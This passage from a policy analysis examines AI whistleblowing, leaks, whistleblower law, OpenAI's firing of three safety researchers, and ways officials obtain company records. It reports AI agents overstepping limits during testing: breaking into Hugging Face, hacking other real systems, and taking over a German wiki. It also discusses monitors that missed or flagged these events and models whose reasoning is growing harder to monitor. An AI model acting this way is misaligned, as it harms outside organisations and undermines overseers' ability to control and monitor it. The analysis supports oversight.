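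An escape alone may not be enough, however. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, but the letters and the subpoena in the table all went to OpenAI. That could be because its agents did more damage, its case came first, or much more information about its case was available.

The detailed records seem to have changed what officials accused OpenAI of more than the level of their response. In early August, officials mostly asked what had happened and whether OpenAI had been negligent. By September, Casar, Blumenthal and Hawley were asking why OpenAI had kept going after it saw the warning signs. All three based their questions on specific dates and findings, which they could hardly have done from the July notices alone. The records probably also saved time. California sued within four months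 of OpenAI's first notice, whereas officials took 25 months to sue over Instagram and 40 months to file a complaint over PFOA. In both cases, they had to do much more work to establish what the company knew.

The effect of the resignation warnings is harder to judge. Hawley wrote two weeks after OpenAI published the report on which he based his charges, but only a day or so after Coxon's post, which suggests that the post affected when he acted. But Congress is usually in recess until after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September, so he might have written that week anyway. Blumenthal also wrote that week, without relying on the warnings. The warnings most plausibly gave Hawley's inquiry a wider scope and a larger audience.

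Casar's conduct shows the difference between the two kinds of disclosure most clearly, because he responded to both. The records of the break-in led him to ask one company for specific information. After Coxon's resignation, he promised a bill to pause advanced AI altogether. The request was narrower and more likely to succeed, but the bill was closer to what the people who resign want.

These explanations also overlap, because the break-in produced many of the records. OpenAI would probably not have published a detailed account of its agents' behaviour in May and June if the agents hadn't attacked another company in July. The German wiki is the closest to a case with plenty of records and little harm. Agents had taken over a public website for weeks, OpenAI hadn't disclosed it, and outsiders could prove it. The case drew a letter from a senator and a good deal of press coverage, but it doesn't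 seem to have prompted its own formal inquiry.

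## Why so few records come out, and how companies answer them

An insider who fears a catastrophe can usually warn the public at much less risk than they would take by publishing the records behind that fear. Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic, but his warning contained no company secrets. If he had taken a folder of test results, Anthropic could have sued him and asked a judge to order him to return it.

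### What an insider risks

Technology companies routinely make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, and this didn't end when OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements in 2024. Its former employees can now call the company reckless, but they still can't publish internal messages to show why. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reports wrongdoing to the authorities, but they are less likely to protect someone who gives documents to a newspaper.

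A company could also sue an insider under trade-secret law. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, which could include model designs, training methods and many evaluation results. Stealing one is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but the crime requires an intent to benefit someone economically, so a whistleblower would seldom be guilty of it.

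Since 2016, federal law has protected people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, or disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. An insider who meets the conditions may also still be sued. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset, because the employee had not yet proved why he took the documents, and ordered him to give them up.

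Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a company can fire someone it suspects of a leak without proving it. An employee who tries to show that a dismissal was retaliation often has little evidence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues can't easily tell which account is true, and some may stay quiet in case she was fired for objecting.

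Some staff who lose their jobs also lose unvested shares or the right to live in the United States. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether a whistleblower can recover unvested equity.

Companies also have new ways to trace a leak. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff had built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. According to AIWI's summary, staff gave it published news articles, and it compared them with internal communications to find out who had seen the leaked information. The Information relied on one anonymous source. The tool apparently identified people with access rather than the leaker, but that may not protect them much if only six people received a memo.

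Companies can trace a leaked record to its source far more easily than an expressed fear. A memo has exact wording and a list of recipients, whereas hundreds of employees may share the same worry about extinction. An insider can reduce the risk of being identified by describing a document to a journalist instead of handing it over, but officials then have only a description, which the company can deny.

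### Which disclosures the law protects

The main legal protections differ in whom they cover and in where a person can take the information.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill |
| Who has protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, former staff, shareholders and job applicants | Current and former staff, independent contractors |
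| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law |
| Who can receive the report | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company | The company's own channel, public authorities | Some people inside the company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
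| Protection for going to the press | No | In some circumstances | No |

SB 53 doesn't protect most of a company's workforce. A data centre engineer who happens to find a hidden test result isn't covered, though an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. Sayidali and colleagues also criticise SB 53 for protecting warnings of danger only if the risk meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. That criticism doesn't apply to someone who reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by skipping a test it promised in its published framework.

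The European rules come from a 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extended to breaches of its own provisions. They are the most permissive about publication. A person can go to the press if the authorities fail to take appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and each member state enforces the rules through its own legislation. A researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to use them against an American employer.

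Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the main bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee the same day. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. A House draft from the same month, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section against retaliation.

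Grassley's bill would cover warnings about conduct that isn't yet illegal, which few existing laws do. Sayidali and colleagues think it's unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had told Congress in June 2026 that the company's test environment was insecure. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would have to show only that the disclosure contributed to it, and could win reinstatement and double back pay.

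Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps in it. One comes from the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, because a company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. Another is that the bill covers a developer's staff and contractors but not the employees of an outside evaluator, who may be the first to notice that a company has published only its better results.

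Such details have mattered before. In 2002, Congress protected people who report fraud at listed companies, but the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress didn't close that gap until 2010. Gitau and colleagues work for groups that campaign for whistleblowers, so they have an interest in finding gaps, but this one is documented.

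### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Journal, they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's explanation that they had violated its protocols. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying its investigation found they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI didn't say what the information was or who had received it.

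Later reports gave more detail about what the company suspected. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research and was one of the three investigators OpenAI had allowed to study the Hugging Face break-in.

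OpenAI had reason to worry about protecting its secrets that autumn. In October it disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and Free Press Journal reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some staff had raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Nobody has publicly connected the three researchers with the device.

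The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of The Information's article about model designs that are harder to monitor, and write that they don't know who was. They also say that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each had a different explanation:

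- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated the break-in. He says the company was writing its policies for that investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from anything he shared.
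- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer what they believe is a mistake.

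On 9 October OpenAI replied that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called their conduct a breach of trust and said its work required a high degree of it. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. According to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

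The two accounts could both be partly right. Managers may have tolerated informal contact with outside researchers that the written policies forbade, in which case OpenAI could cite the rule and the researchers could cite normal practice. The policies in force during the summer, and any messages in which managers approved the contacts, would do much to settle the dispute. The Signal chats would help less, because disappearing messages are consistent with both a leak and an ordinary wish for privacy, and neither side can now easily prove what they contained.

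Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and requested answers by 13 November. The term "whistleblowers" is awkward for the researchers, who say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Casar still had no subpoena, so this was a level one response.

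The law probably wouldn't have protected the three even if they had passed a safety concern to an outside group. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, explained that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outsiders, though he reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were fair. A rule that let any employee send model designs to any outside group would be hard to defend. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and the law doesn't distinguish between invited evaluators and other outside groups.

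The researchers' main fear is that colleagues will stop talking to outside experts because they don't know what they are allowed to share. OpenAI's limits on sharing had been disputed before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, one of them on a safety team. One of the two, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had checked a brainstorming document for sensitive material before sending it to three outside researchers for comments. Nobody has measured the effect of these cases on the staff who stayed. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out in writing how employees may work with outside groups, which would help even if OpenAI was right to fire them.

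### What releasing a record can cost the public

A company may keep its records secret for safety as well as to protect its reputation. Criminals can use logs of a successful hacking test to repeat it, and a description of weak safeguards can help people get round them. Details of a model's design could let a rival catch up, and the rival might be less careful. A statement of fear carries none of these risks because it contains no technical information.

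Leaks about safety can also damage safety work. The article about less monitorable designs looked like a warning, but Korbak and colleagues write that it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They don't explain how, but companies may have become more reluctant to discuss unreleased designs with one another, or competitors may have concluded from the article that such designs were worth trying.

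Staff may also respond to leaks by writing less down. The most direct evidence is a September 2025 Washington Post report that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, about six weeks after Frances Haugen's documents became public. Current and former employees said Meta advised researchers to describe their findings more vaguely or to involve lawyers so that legal privilege would cover their work. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. Both accounts could be true, because a company can approve many studies and still discourage staff from recording blunt conclusions.

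Google's conduct suggests that lawful demands for documents, like leaks, can lead companies to keep fewer records. In 2008, when regulators were examining its business, Google told employees to be careful what they wrote and stopped saving many internal chats by default. In a 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He ruled against Google despite the missing messages.

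Records can also improve what people say. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest rate meetings after five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the meetings before and after the change. They found that less experienced members became more inclined to conform but also came better prepared, and that the second effect seemed larger. But unlike central bankers, who have to meet, a company can decide not to run a test.

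Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots sent few safety reports to the Federal Aviation Administration in the 1970s because the agency could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports and removing names. It has since received more than a million. AI companies might report near misses more freely to a similar body, but officials would then lose much of the evidence they need to punish a company. A government could collect confidential reports of minor events and still require named reports of serious ones.

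### How companies reply to a document

When a damaging record does come out, the company usually accepts that the document is real but disputes the conclusions people draw from it.

Companies often object that critics have taken a passage out of context. In January 2026 New Mexico's attorney general filed internal Meta messages in court that suggested Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the company's chatbots. A Meta spokesman accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and said the same papers showed Zuckerberg saying that younger users shouldn't have access to sexually explicit chatbots. An official can test this reply by reading the whole exchange and checking what decisions followed. If a company complains about missing context but won't provide it, officials have a reason to demand it.

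xAI used a version of the argument that a record is outdated. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the company's lawyers blamed "deprecated instructions", meaning old ones that developers intend to retire, in a letter to members of Congress that AIWI describes. The age of an instruction matters much less than whether it was still running. A deployment log could show when xAI put the instructions into use and when it removed them. The same question applies to an old policy or test result, since a two-year-old memo may describe a practice that the company never changed.

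OpenAI's account of its new monitoring is an example of "already fixed". On 29 October 2026, the day of Casar's letter, the company said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the people who built the monitors knew what had happened. A better test would use incidents the designers had never seen. It would also count false alarms, since staff may ignore a monitor that raises an alert every hour, and on-call staff had already let the test continue after an alert in June. Even if the new monitors work perfectly, that doesn't show what executives knew at the time.

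It is harder to blame one company for a problem the whole industry shares. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor and wants "to prevent a race into unmonitorability", as Koch quotes him. Koch objects that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it admitted was harder to monitor. Officials could ask each developer for the same measurement of monitorability over time. If all the figures are falling, Pachocki is right about the industry, and a rule that binds every company makes more sense than a case against OpenAI. But competition is a poor excuse for a company whose figure is falling much faster than the others.

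A company can also dispute a journalist's summary without disputing most of the facts. When OpenAI denied having disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, it told The Next Web that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety, which is close to the arrangement the Financial Times had described. An official could ignore the word "disbanded" and ask who signed each risk assessment before and after the change.

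### Getting records without a leak

Officials can obtain many of the same records without asking anybody to risk a career.

| Route | Who chooses what officials see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The insider | High personal risk, missing context |
| Mandatory incident report | The company, within a legal definition | Covers only events that the company notices and classifies as reportable |
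| Embedded auditor | The auditor, within the access granted | The company may be able to limit or end the access |
| Official demand | The official, subject to challenge in court | Slow, and the official must know what to ask for |

Incident reports arrive fastest, but they cover only dangers that have already caused an incident. Notices to victims may be a useful addition. Nolan reports that around the end of September 2026 OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". Many of these organisations presumably have their own logs, which would make it harder for OpenAI to leave anything out of its account.

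An embedded auditor can read messages and raw test results before anything goes wrong. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Later that month, AI companies also committed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator in a voluntary accord with the White House. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court would enforce it. METR's investigation had already shown that a few outsiders can find a lot in six days, even though a company can still keep much off limits.

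Korbak, Wang and Balesni were dismissed within days of the accord. Whatever the reason, an auditor learns less if staff are afraid to answer questions. A law could fix this by letting employees give an auditor any relevant information, including trade secrets, as long as the auditor keeps it confidential. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and Obernolte's draft provides for audits by independent verification organisations. An auditor may still hesitate to offend a company that chooses and pays it.

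Official demands have the most force. A company that ignores a subpoena risks a court order, whereas OpenAI could decline Casar's request for logs with little consequence. The Next Web reports that 42 state attorneys general have subpoenaed OpenAI about its advertising, user data and internal policies. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI about six weeks before he sued the company in November, so he may have had records that the public hasn't seen.

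An insider can make an official demand for records much more precise without copying anything. An employee whom SB 53 covers could tell the state attorney general that a particular test took place in a particular week and that managers discussed the result by email. The attorney general could then subpoena the test records and the emails. The employee would take far less legal risk than a leaker, and OpenAI's tool for tracing leaks would have no published article to compare with the company's messages.
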